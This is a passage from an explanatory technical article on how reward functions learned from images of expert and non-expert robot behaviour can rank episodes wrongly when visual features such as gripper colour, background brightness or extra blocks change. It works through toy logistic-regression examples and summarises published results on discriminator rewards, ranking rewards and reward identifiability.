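# How reward functions learned from image demonstrations fail when visual features change

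## Learning a reward function from images of expert and non-expert behaviour

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and changes its behaviour to increase the total. The reward function calculates these rewards. Programmers can write it by hand or fit it to recordings of people and machines doing the task well and badly. If the recordings are video, the learned function takes an image and outputs a score, and developers can in principle use it to train a new agent in another room or with a different camera or robot. But the score can depend on how the room looked as well as on what the agent did.

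Take a robot arm that has to lift a red cube off a table. The *state* s is the physical situation at one moment: the angles of the joints, the place of the cube, whether the fingers hold it. A camera turns the state into an *image*. The *policy* is the rule by which the arm chooses its next motor command. One attempt from start to stop is an episode, and its *return* is the sum of the rewards along the way, usually with a discount γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

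G = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Suppose the true reward is 1 for every moment the cube is at least ten centimetres above the table and 0 otherwise. An arm gets a high return if it lifts the cube early and keeps holding it up, and zero if it only pushes the cube around. A *demonstration* is a recorded episode, here a sequence of images without the motor commands. It may come from an expert, such as a person who controls the arm skilfully, or from a non-expert.

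### Why learn a reward, and why move it

In a simulator, the true reward for the cube is one line of code, because the program can read the cube's height directly. On a workshop bench, it can't. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that rewards written as programs suit simulators and instrumented rooms, but in ordinary scenes the quantities they need are noisy, incomplete or missing.

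Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They identified its central problem as degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every episode optimal, including the expert's. Fu, Luo and Levine recall a less trivial case in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017): adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a step from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state, leaves the best policy unchanged. Expert demonstrations alone therefore cannot determine which reward the expert was pursuing, so the form of the network and the choice of non-expert data must help narrow the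 possibilities.

An alternative to learning a reward function is to copy the expert's actions. But according to the Stanford lecture *Learning Rewards*, copying involves no reasoning about outcomes, and the expert may be able to move in ways the robot cannot. The lecture reports a robot experiment with 50 demonstrations in which direct imitation succeeded 26% of the time, while a policy trained on a learned success classifier succeeded 62% of the time.

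Copying does even worse when the setting changes. Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. The copied policy scored −58.8. A new policy, trained on the damaged body with the learned reward, scored 130.3 by turning the body round and crawling on the hind legs; training on the true reward gave 315.5. In a maze with a moved wall, the copied policy headed for the old route, which was now blocked. People have such cases in mind when they repeat Ng and Russell's remark, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". But Fu and colleagues changed the mechanics of the body and the maze, so their tests don't show that a reward computed from images still works when colours or textures change.

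Separate evidence shows that copied policies are fragile to changes in appearance. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten robot policies that turn images and an instruction into actions, using altered scenes. One that relied on a single external camera fell from 95.3% success to 16.8% when the camera moved, though only to 92.5% when the background changed. This is a reason to look for something more robust than a copied policy, but the experiment did not test whether a reward function trained on the same images would be more robust.

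### A classifier as a reward

The most direct way to get a score out of images is to train a classifier, called a discriminator, on frames from both kinds of episode. It gives each frame a number D between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the frame came from the expert. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, write the training objective as

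maximise over ψ:  E_expert[log D_ψ(s)] + E_agent[log(1 − D_ψ(s))]

where ψ stands for the adjustable weights of the network, E for an average, and s for whatever the network receives, in this case a frame. The agent's own frames make up the non-expert class. This is the usual cross-entropy objective for telling two classes apart: each term is close to zero when the classifier is confidently right and strongly negative when it is confidently wrong. The reward is then

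R(s) = −log(1 − D(s)).

A frame with D = 0.9 gets a reward of 2.30, one with D = 0.5 gets 0.69, and one with D = 0.1 gets 0.11. The arm gets a high return by producing frames that the classifier classifies as expert.

With enough data and a flexible enough network, the best classifier satisfies D/(1 − D) = p_E/p_A, where p_E and p_A are the frequencies of the frame in the expert and non-expert data. Substituting this into the reward gives R = log(1 + p_E/p_A). The reward therefore depends on the cube only through this ratio. A frame with the cube in the air scores well because such frames are common in expert recordings and rare in the others. A desk lamp that stood only in the expert's room would raise the score for the same reason.

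In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the classifier and the policy train in alternation, each against the latest version of the other. This is a problem if the reward will be used after training. If training succeeds completely, the agent's frames match the expert's, the classifier outputs 0.5 for every frame, and the reward is flat. Fu and colleagues conclude that such a classifier is unsuitable as a reward, and they build theirs from a separate reward term that does not become flat when the policy matches the expert. Training the classifier once, on a fixed set of successes and failures, also preserves the contrast, but according to the Stanford lecture, the policy may then reach images that are unlike any in the set and that the classifier happens to score highly.

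### Rewards from rankings and from the clock

A classifier has two bins, and behaviour comes in more grades than that. An arm may miss the cube, knock it, grip it and drop it, or lift it slowly. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, train on episodes that someone has put in order from worst to best. Their network r̂ scores each frame, the frame scores add up to a total for the episode, and the totals of two episodes A and B give a probability that B is the better one:

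P(B better than A) = exp r̂(B) / (exp r̂(A) + exp r̂(B)).

The loss is −log of this probability, summed over all pairs in which B ranks higher. If the clumsy episode totals 1 and the good one totals 3, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the totals are swapped, the loss rises to 2.13. The all-zero reward no longer fits, because it assigns a probability of 0.5 to every pair.

A reward learned from ranked demonstrations can also favour behaviour better than the best example in the data. An ordinary inverse method finds a reward that makes the demonstrator nearly optimal, so a poor demonstrator produces a poor agent. A reward fitted to a ranking instead depends on which features increase as behaviour improves, and it can keep rising beyond the best demonstration. On Atari games and simulated walking robots, Brown and colleagues often got more than twice the performance of the best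 demonstration. This extrapolation is reliable only if the reward depends on relevant features, but any feature that increased with rank in the data can fit the ranked pairs, whether or not it is relevant.

Later frames of an expert video are normally closer to the finished task, so frame order can be used to learn a reward. *Rank2Reward* (Yang, Tjia et al., 2024) applies the same exponential formula to pairs of frames from one expert video, treating the later frame as the preferred one. This gives each frame a utility û. The method converts û into a probability of progress, 1/(1 + exp(−û)), and uses the logarithm of that probability as the reward. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) labels frame t of an expert video with T frames as having progress t/T, so frame 40 of 100 gets 0.4. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng et al., 2021) trains a network φ that places matching stages of different videos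 close together. It averages φ's output over the final frames of all demonstrations to get a goal point g, and sets the reward to −‖φ(s) − g‖²/κ, where κ is a scaling constant, so frames closer to the typical ending get a higher reward.

This labelling takes almost no human effort, but it assumes that progress keeps pace with time. Zhang and colleagues object that real progress is uneven, because careful alignment can look like a long plateau and completing one step can bring a sudden jump. Expert video also lacks failures such as dropped cubes. Yang and colleagues say that a ranking trained only on expert frames cannot score other situations meaningfully, so they multiply their progress term by (D/(1 − D))^α, a discriminator term with an adjustable weight α. Their method therefore still contrasts expert with non-expert images, even though it was designed around expert video.

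### Where the non-expert images come from

The behaviours a reward function can distinguish depend heavily on the non-expert examples. Random behaviour is the easiest kind to collect. A robot arm moving at random produces many images of a cube lying still, from which a classifier can learn to associate a raised cube with the expert, but it doesn't produce examples of near misses. Żołna and colleagues also use random episodes, recorded in both the expert's and the agent's setting, to identify irrelevant visual differences. Since these episodes contain no purposeful behaviour, any remaining difference between the two sets of images must be irrelevant to the task. The early frames of ordinary episodes work nearly as well, because little has happened yet.

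Weak demonstrators provide examples of behaviour between random and expert. For the walking robots, Brown and colleagues created these demonstrators by saving an agent's policy at regular intervals during training, then recorded an episode from each version. The resulting sequence shows gradual improvement, which random movements do not.

A reward model can learn finer distinctions, such as between a firm grip and one that slips at the last moment, from failed attempts at the task itself. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that such failures are scarce because they take up robot time, can be dangerous to produce, and tend to be filtered out of public datasets, since most robot learning copies experts. They found that three current reward models tended to give high scores to behaviour that people rejected, which they attribute to this shortage. In one of their videos, a robot lifts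 a lid and knocks it into a bowl it had been told to avoid, yet the predicted reward keeps rising. When they gave one of the models real failure videos as examples, it agreed with people more.

Developers of large models now deliberately collect or manufacture failures. *Robometer* draws on more than a million episodes, including failed ones, from 21 kinds of robot body, and combines progress labels with comparisons between episodes. Liang and colleagues also play stretches of expert video backwards, so that a lifted cube goes back down, and pair videos with the wrong instruction. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) labels failures in more detail, and its model predicts the type of failure, its outcome and the state of any recovery, alongside progress and success. Tian and colleagues stress that manufactured failures are limited because a perturbed success does not show a robot reacting to its own mistakes.

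Finally, the agent's own episodes are non-expert data, and training keeps producing more of them. They cover the situations the current policy gets into, including those where it has found a flaw in the reward. But as the agent improves, some of its frames show a properly lifted cube under a non-expert label. The Stanford lecture proposes balancing the two classes in training, which keeps the classifier's output for successful states at 0.5 or above. This limits the effect of the wrong labels but doesn't correct them.

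### Changing the scene

The *source domain* is the setting where the training demonstrations were recorded, and the *target domain* is the setting where the reward is later used. A *visual shift* is a difference in how scenes look between the two. In the simplest case, the physical events are the same and only the way they are turned into images differs, so a state s produces the image f_S(s) in the source and f_T(s) in the target. The true return of an episode is then identical in both domains, so if the learned scores r̂(f_T(s)) rank two episodes differently from r̂(f_S(s)), the change in appearance is the only cause.

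*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) separates purely visual changes from those that also alter what an expert would do. This distinction applies to the cube roughly as follows.

| What changes | Example | Would the expert act differently? |
|---|---|---|
| Light and image quality | Lamp instead of daylight, blur | No |
| Surroundings | Wooden table, a mug in the background | No |
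| Colour of a task object | A darker red cube | No |
| Camera | Moved to the left, view partly blocked | No |
| Robot body | A new arm or gripper | Yes |
| Position or shape of the cube | Further away, or larger | Yes |

A new robot body is a visual shift because it changes every image, but it also changes which motor commands are correct. In an example from Zakka and colleagues, a human hand puts five pens in a cup by scooping them up together, while a two-fingered gripper may have to move them one at a time. The goal is the same for both, so a reward could in principle transfer even though the actions cannot. Visual shifts can also be small. Żołna and colleagues changed the gripper from light to dark in the expert's images to imitate the scratches and wear that real robots pick up after data collection.

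Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Pixels* that recent vision-based reward models "tend to memorize specific pixel distributions" and fail outside their training conditions. They make this claim to motivate their own method, and "fail" can mean several things, so it remains unclear how badly such changes affect reward functions.

### Three ways for a reward to degrade

In this invented example, a human judge has ranked four episodes from best to worst, and a reward function scores them correctly in the source domain. The numbers below show how it might score the same episodes after the scene changes.

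| Episode | Source score | Target: order kept | Target: uninformative | Target: order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts the cube and holds it | 9 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Lifts it, then drops it | 6 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3 |
| Pushes it along the table | 3 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 5 |
| Never reaches it | 1 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 6 |
| Share of pairs in the right order | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The bottom row shows what Tian and colleagues call preference ordering accuracy. Among pairs where people have a preference, it is the share that the reward model ranks in the same order as people do. Guessing gives 0.5. Their three models scored 0.72 to 0.77 on picking up and placing objects, and 0.52 to 0.62 on using tools.

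If the scores change but still rank episodes in the same order, a user can still pick the better of two episodes, and an agent can often still learn from the scores. For example, adding the same constant to every frame's reward leaves the best policy unchanged if all episodes are the same length. Compressing some parts of the score range more than others preserves the order of individual episodes, but it can change which of two policies has the higher average score when their scores vary between episodes.

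Uninformative scores leave an agent without guidance. It may learn nothing, or wander towards whatever the noise happens to favour.

Ranking reversal is worse, because the reward function still clearly separates good behaviour from poor behaviour but gives the poor behaviour the higher score. It can arise when something that accompanied expert behaviour in the source accompanies poor behaviour in the target. Accuracy averaged over many pairs can hide a reversal. A reward function that orders five of the six pairs above correctly has an accuracy of 0.83, but if the pair it gets wrong is the top one, it prefers dropping the cube to holding it.

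## How a change in appearance can reverse the ranking of two behaviours

A reward function with only two features can reverse the ranking of two behaviours. As an illustration, suppose a network has already reduced each image to two numbers, u and s, with values chosen for easy arithmetic. The number u is +1 if the cube is lifted and −1 if it is not. The number s (for shade, not state) is +2 if the gripper is dark and −2 if it is light. The experts all used a dark gripper and lifted the cube, so every expert frame is (+1, +2). The non-experts all used a light gripper and never lifted the cube, so every non-expert frame is (−1, −2).

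### When the gripper counts for more than the cube

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a *logit* z, and converts the logit into the classifier's output D:

z = w_u·u + w_s·s,  D = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Gradient descent starts with both weights at zero and repeatedly moves them in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. It adds a multiple of (1, 2) to the weights both when it raises the logit of an expert frame and when it lowers the logit of a non-expert frame, because both features are negative in non-expert frames. After every step, the weight on the gripper feature is twice the weight on the cube feature, only because the gripper feature's values are twice as large. Weights of (1, 2) give logits of +5 and −5, and the classifier separates the training frames almost perfectly.

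*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of this. If some weighting classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent turns the weights towards the max-margin solution, which is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a score at least 1 on the correct side of zero. In this example that vector is (0.2, 0.4), which has a length of 0.45. A classifier that used only the gripper would need a weight of 0.5, and one that used only the cube would need a weight of 1.

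The target domain can contain combinations that never occurred in training. With weights (1, 2) and the reward R = −log(1 − D), the four possible frames score as follows.

| Frame | Logit | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lift, dark gripper (expert in the source) | +5 | 5.007 |
| Failure, dark gripper | +3 | 3.049 |
| Lift, light gripper | −3 | 0.049 |
| Failure, light gripper (non-expert in the source) | −5 | 0.007 |

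A failure with a dark gripper scores far above a lift with a light one, which reverses their ranking. If both behaviours have the light gripper, the lift still scores higher, but the gap in reward shrinks from 5.0 to 0.04. If both have the dark gripper, the gap is about 2. The logits differ by 2 in both cases, but this reward is almost flat where D is close to zero. Żołna and colleagues found in experiments that changing the gripper's colour hurts learning, and the model shows one way this can happen.

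For a better behaviour A and a worse behaviour B, the difference in logits is

z_A − z_B = w_u·(u_A − u_B) + w_s·(s_A − s_B).

The reward rises with the logit, so the sign of this difference decides the order. If the two behaviours have the same shade, the last term is zero and A still ranks above B as long as w_u is positive. The order reverses when B's weighted advantage in shade exceeds A's weighted advantage on the task. In the example, a lift adds 2 to the logit, and so does each unit of advantage in shade. B therefore ranks above A when its advantage in shade is more than one unit, which is a quarter of the difference between the dark and light grippers.

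Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses the same kind of model with any number of features. When every feature predicts the training label perfectly, the max-margin weights are proportional to the sizes of the features. A task feature of size a and a spurious feature of size b therefore contribute a² and b² to the logit, and the classifier misjudges a frame with the spurious feature flipped if b² exceeds a². Here a = 1 and b = 2, so the result is 1 − 4 = −3. Contributions from several spurious features add up. Suppose the task feature has size 2 and the gripper and a lamp each have size 1.5. Flipping only the gripper gives 4 + 2.25 − 2.25 = 4, so the frame is still classified correctly. Flipping both gives 4 − 4.5 = −0.5, a failure that a test changing one feature at a time would miss.

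If the features are sometimes wrong in training, their reliability matters instead of their size. Alavi shows that, with unlimited data and features that err independently, a feature that agrees with the label with probability p contributes log(p/(1 − p)). A cube detector that is right 90% of the time contributes 2.20, less than the 2.94 from a gripper colour that matches the label 95% of the time. A detector that is right 99% of the time contributes 4.60 and outweighs the gripper colour.

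In practice, a few experts might have light grippers. In the two-feature model, adding a single expert frame (+1, −2) solves the problem, because the shortest vector that fits all the data is then (1, 0), which puts no weight on the gripper. But this may not work when images contain many other details. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) simulated examples with one feature that always gave the right label, a spurious feature ten times as large that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 298 features of pure noise. After training on 1,000 examples, logistic regression classified all of them correctly. On test data where the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing. The model had used the spurious feature for most examples and the noise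 to memorise the exceptions.

A discriminator reward is a classifier, like the models Puli and colleagues studied. In *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023) argue that if the ratio of expert to agent frames is easier to estimate from spurious features, a policy trained on the discriminator can end up in states that have those features without behaving meaningfully.

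### When the task feature changes sign

In the case described so far, two behaviours filmed with the same gripper keep their ranking, because the gripper's shade contributes equally to both rewards. The ranking can reverse if the task feature itself depends on how the scene looks.

Suppose the network detects a lift by taking the brightness at a spot above the table and subtracting the brightness at a spot on the table. The cube has brightness 0.6 and the background is a dark cloth with brightness 0.1. The feature is 0.6 − 0.1 = +0.5 when the cube is in the air and 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5 when it is on the table. A weight of 10 turns these into logits of +5 and −5, as before. If the cloth is replaced with a pale one of brightness 0.9, the lift gives 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 and a logit of −3, while the failure, with the cube still on the table, gives +0.3 and a logit of +3. These are the same reversed scores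 as in the gripper example, but here both behaviours have the same background and gripper.

The feature equals k·u, where k is the brightness of the cube minus that of the background. Adding this factor to the earlier formula covers both causes of reversal, for two behaviours that share a background:

z_A − z_B = w_u·k·(u_A − u_B) + w_s·(s_A − s_B).

The ranking stays the same if the total is positive and reverses if it is negative. If the total is near zero, the scores are uninformative, for example when the cloth is as bright as the cube and the shades are equal. If k is negative, the ranking reverses for every pair of a lift and a failure unless a difference in shade compensates. If k is positive, it reverses only for pairs with a large enough difference in shade. A test that applies the same visual change to all videos can therefore detect a change in the sign of k but miss a dependence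 on the gripper.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found a real network whose task feature similarly depended on the scene. They trained it on a small grid game in which the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal block and 0 otherwise. The agent covers the block when it arrives, so in the training images the block disappears exactly when the agent succeeds. The network had learned to give a high score when no goal block was visible. When the researchers removed the block, the score was close to 1 although the agent had reached nothing. When they added many blocks and let the agent reach one, the score was negative, lower than the score for the scene with no block.

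But the same network did little harm in a game with two goals. Its scores were about 0 on arrival and slightly below 0 elsewhere. These values were wrong but in the right order, and agents trained on them did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues expect a catastrophic failure only in a different game, where the agent could reach an object that deletes the goal blocks.

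### Many rewards fit the same demonstrations

The training frames in the gripper example don't determine which weights are right, because any weights with w_u + 2w_s > 0, including these four pairs, classify every frame correctly.

| Weights (cube, gripper) | Lift, light gripper | Failure, dark gripper | Failure, light gripper |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | −3 | +3 | −5 |
| (1, 1) | −1 | +1 | −3 |
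| (0, 1) | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| (1, 0) | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Only the last row ranks both lifts above both failures. The ideal classifier from the previous section cannot rank a lift with a light gripper, because such a lift appears in neither class and its ratio p_E/p_A is 0/0.

The training method then determines which row is learned. Gradient descent from zero gives the first row. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam, the most common optimiser in deep learning, tends towards the largest margin available when no single weight may exceed a fixed cap. In this example, that gives the second row. The proof assumes that each step uses the whole dataset. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) reports that with one example per step, Adam can converge to the same solution as gradient descent on some datasets. Soudry and colleagues add that coordinate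 descent, which changes one weight at a time, favours the largest margin for a given sum of absolute weights. That gives the third row, where the cube has no influence.

The initial weights also matter, because training moves them towards their limiting ratio extremely slowly. If the weight on the cube started at 10 and the weight on the gripper at 0, gradient descent would still eventually approach the ratio 1 to 2. But at a step size of 1, it would take tens of billions of steps before a lift with a light gripper scored below a failure with a dark one. A network that already has a strong task feature could therefore rank the two behaviours correctly throughout any realistic training run.

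More demonstrations of the same kind would not help. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) analyse what remains unknown about a reward after unlimited data. They show that episodes recorded in one environment do not constrain the reward for steps that are unreachable there. If the gripper's shade counts as part of the state, a lift with a light gripper is unreachable in the experts' laboratory. Skalse and colleagues conclude that when the reachable states in two environments are very different, a reward is not guaranteed to transfer to the new one. How the reward behaves there will "mostly depend on the inductive bias of the learning algorithm", meaning tendencies of the training method such as those in the table.

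### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Even demonstrations from every state would not determine a single reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain why in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. They assume an expert who chooses better actions more often but gives every action some probability. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k numbers. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the expert's policy provides only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n free numbers in the reward, one per state.

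Much of this freedom is harmless. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant multiplies every return by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. Potential shaping, which adds the term γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) from the previous section, also leaves the best policy unchanged. Suppose the true reward is 1 for every step that ends with the cube in the air, the discount γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 when the cube is in the air and 0 when it is on the table.

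| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lift the cube | 1 | 1 + 9 − 0 = 10 |
| Keep holding it | 1 | 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 |
| Drop it | 0 | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 |
| Leave it on the table | 0 | 0 |

An arm that lifts the cube at once and holds it forever gets 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 under the true reward, and 10 + 0 + 0 + … = 10 under the shaped one. An arm that lifts the cube and drops it on the next step gets 1 under the true reward and 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 under the shaped one. The totals agree because each potential is added at the end of one step and subtracted at the start of the next, which leaves only the potential of the first state. But on any single step, holding the cube earns the same shaped reward as leaving it on the table, so someone who compared only single-step scores might reject a reward that trains the right policy.

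In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) set out exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. The two must differ only by positive scaling, potential shaping, and a third change that moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. If an action has two equally likely outcomes, rewards of 0 and 2 are equivalent to rewards of 1 and 1. But this equivalence depends on the probabilities. In an environment where the second outcome happens 90% of the time, the first pair averages 1.8 and the second still averages 1. Preserving only the best policy is a weaker requirement, since lowering the reward for an already inferior action doesn't change which policy is best.

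A small difference between the values of two reward functions can be worse than a large one. Skalse and Abate point out that multiplying a reward by a tiny positive number and by a tiny negative number gives two almost equal rewards that rank all policies in opposite orders. Multiplying a reward by a thousand changes its values greatly but leaves the ranking the same.

With a light gripper throughout, a lift scores 0.049 and a failure 0.007. These are the source rewards scaled down and shifted by a constant, so by these rules the best policy is still to lift if all episodes have the same length. The small gap becomes a problem when the reward has other terms that did not shrink with it. For example, if each step of arm movement carries a penalty of 0.1, lifting was clearly worthwhile at a gap of 5.0, but at a gap of 0.04 the arm does better to stay still.

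Differences in episode length can also reverse the ranking. Suppose a developer uses the logit itself as the reward. With a light gripper, the reward is −3 for each frame of a lift and −5 for each frame of a failure. An arm that holds the cube for 40 frames totals −120, while one that knocks it off the table and ends the episode after 10 frames totals −50. With the dark gripper, the same behaviours would total +200 and +30.

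An agent may also be able to change its own appearance. If a light gripper looks darker in a shadow, with s = −0.5 instead of −2, a failure in the shadow has a logit of −2, which is higher than the −3 for a lift in full light. The policy can then get more learned reward by keeping the gripper in the shadow than by lifting the cube. A separate theorem links the size of such reward errors to regret, the true return that the agent loses.

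### What several experts add

Cao and colleagues show that a second expert can remove most of the remaining ambiguity. If two experts pursue the same reward in environments where actions have sufficiently different effects, or with different discount rates, their policies together determine the reward up to an added constant. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned this into a condition on the rank of a matrix that researchers can check in advance. They recovered the reward up to a constant in a 100-square grid world from two experts whose moves went in unintended directions at different rates.

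This result assumes exact knowledge of the experts' policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how badly it can fail without that knowledge. In their example, the true reward is 1 in one of two states and 0 in the other. The first expert's actions don't affect the next state, and the second's affect it only slightly. The rank condition holds, but both experts look nearly optimal under the negative of the true reward. In a third environment, where actions matter, a policy trained on that negative reward loses about 4.81, where earning 1 at every step would total 10. The experts' environments therefore have to differ substantially.

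In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) request each new demonstration in the environment where they expect it to reveal most about the reward. Their method learned equally transferable rewards from as few as a fifth of the demonstrations other methods needed. But it assumes that the features the reward depends on are already known, and finding those features is a large part of the problem when learning a reward from images.

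All these results concern environments that differ in what actions do, for example because the mass of the cube or the friction of the table varies. Repainting the gripper does not change the effects of actions. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes something that changes independently of the agent's actions and everything else, no number of experts can identify the reward, even up to a constant. The colour of the gripper and the light in the room are usually of this kind. If the true reward included a bonus of 10 whenever a lamp was on, an expert who could not affect the lamp would behave exactly as it would without the bonus, so its behaviour cannot show whether the bonus exists.

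A learned reward can transfer to new conditions even if the demonstrations do not fully identify it. Rolland and colleagues tested a grid world where wind pushed the agent. The reward remained ambiguous because the experts could not influence the wind, but the reward recovered from four experts acting under different wind patterns still produced an optimal policy under new ones. For the cube, demonstrations with both dark and light grippers would show that lifting is better with either. If the learned reward correctly explains the experts' choices with both grippers, it cannot rely on a task feature whose sign flips between them. The demonstrations would not determine how much the reward adds for a dark gripper, however, so a failure with a dark gripper might still score higher than a lift with a light one.

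Ranked episodes can help with this remaining question. If someone ranks a lift with a light gripper above a failure with a dark one, that rules out every reward function that gives the gripper more weight than the cube, which no expert's behaviour could do. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons between pieces of episodes can identify the reward for every possible step, provided that people make mistakes more often when two pieces have similar returns, and do so at a known rate. Even then, the comparisons do not constrain the reward for a gripper colour that none of the compared episodes could have contained.

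## How training makes the reward depend on irrelevant features

In the gripper example, the non-expert frames stayed the same throughout training. In adversarial imitation learning, they come from the agent, so they change as it learns. Once the agent starts lifting the cube, a lifted cube no longer distinguishes the expert's frames from the agent's. The classifier can then reduce its loss only by using features that still differ between them.

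### What an improving agent does to the classifier

Take the weights (1, 2) from the gripper example, and suppose the agent now lifts the cube in every frame, still with a light gripper. Expert frames remain (+1, +2), and the agent's frames have become (+1, −2). In gradient descent, each expert frame moves the weights by a multiple of (1 − D) times its features, and each agent frame by the same multiple of −D times its features. The classifier's output D is 0.993 for the expert frame and 0.047 for the agent frame, so one frame of each kind moves the weights in the direction

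0.007 × (1, 2) − 0.047 × (1, −2) = (−0.04, +0.11).

Training lowers the weight on the cube and raises the weight on the gripper. If training continued on these frames, the weight on the cube would shrink towards zero, and the classifier would eventually score frames by the gripper alone.

Real agents improve gradually, and real features are noisy. Suppose the cube is in the air in 80% of expert frames, and the gripper looks dark in 90% of expert frames but only 10% of agent frames, regardless of what the agent does. If the two features vary independently within each class, the ideal classifier's logit, log(p_E/p_A), is the sum of a cube term and a gripper term. A dark gripper always raises the logit by 4.39 compared with a light one. How much a lifted cube raises it depends on how often the agent already lifts the cube.

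| Agent's frames with the cube in the air | Added to the logit by a lift | Added to the reward by a lift (light gripper) | The same, if both grippers looked alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.98 | 2.27 | 4.21 |
| 10% | 3.58 | 0.61 | 2.00 |
| 40% | 1.79 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the cube affects the reward more than the gripper does, so a lift with a light gripper ranks above a failure with a dark one. In the second row, the failure ranks higher, although the gripper's contribution has not changed. In both right-hand columns, the reward for lifting disappears once the agent lifts as often as the expert, but it shrinks much sooner when the grippers differ. When the agent lifts half as often as the expert, lifting with different grippers adds about a fifth as much reward as lifting with matching ones.

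Żołna and colleagues describe the same sequence. At first, the classifier can use either task-relevant or spurious features. As the agent improves, the task-relevant features predict the label less well, so the classifier has to rely more on the spurious ones and the reward becomes uninformative. They expect the problem to be worse in robotics than in image generation, where adversarial training first succeeded. An image generator controls every pixel and can remove any difference the classifier finds, but a robot arm cannot change the colour of its gripper, the brightness of the room or the starting position of the objects.

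This is a particular problem for reusing the reward, because a developer who saves the classifier at the end of training may save the version that depends least on the cube.

### A lifting task with two extra blocks

Żołna and colleagues demonstrated the problem with simulated robot arms in a paper first posted in 2019. For each task, people recorded 100 demonstrations by steering the arm with a motion controller. Each episode lasted 200 steps and earned a true reward of 1 for every step in which the task was complete, so the maximum return was 200. The researchers used this true reward to evaluate the imitation agents, not to train them.

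"Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning" compares its method, TRAIL, with GAIL and with a stronger version of GAIL that uses *actor early stopping*. Early stopping restarts an episode when the agent seems to be succeeding, so that few successful frames enter the training data labeled as non-expert. It triggers when the classifier's score has stayed above the episode's median for ten steps in a row, so it doesn't need the true reward. GAIL with early stopping matched human performance on three tasks. Stopping after a fixed number of steps could also work very well, but the best number differed between tasks.

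When the expert's gripper was recoloured from light to dark, GAIL with early stopping got worse at lifting a block, even though its training included random changes to the images. TRAIL solved the task and outperformed the human demonstrators.

In another test, the robot looked the same in both sets of images, but an extra blue block and an extra green block lay beside the red one. The return of GAIL with early stopping fell from about 165 to about 30, while TRAIL reached about 180. A policy that copied the expert's actions performed about as well as it had without the extra blocks, so the blocks had not made the lifting itself much harder.

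Żołna and colleagues attribute the drop to memorisation. The classifier could reach perfect accuracy by memorising where the blocks lay at the start of the 100 demonstrations, because the agent's episodes began with other arrangements. To test this, they ran a seeded version in which the agent's training episodes also began from arrangements in the demonstrations, so the classifier could no longer use block positions to tell the agent from the demonstrator. GAIL with early stopping did much better, even though its evaluation episodes still began from ordinary random arrangements. Because the two versions differed only in whether the starting positions revealed the label, this is the most direct evidence that a spurious feature caused the failure.

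Generic regularisation cannot easily prevent this memorisation, because a useful classifier must locate the red block, and a network that can locate one block can locate the others. The researchers also trained a small classifier on features from a fixed, randomly initialised network, which made the irrelevant positions harder to exploit. With early stopping, this method outperformed the copied policy on the task with extra blocks, but it scored lower than TRAIL and could still overfit.

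### Expert behaviour that the classifier rejects

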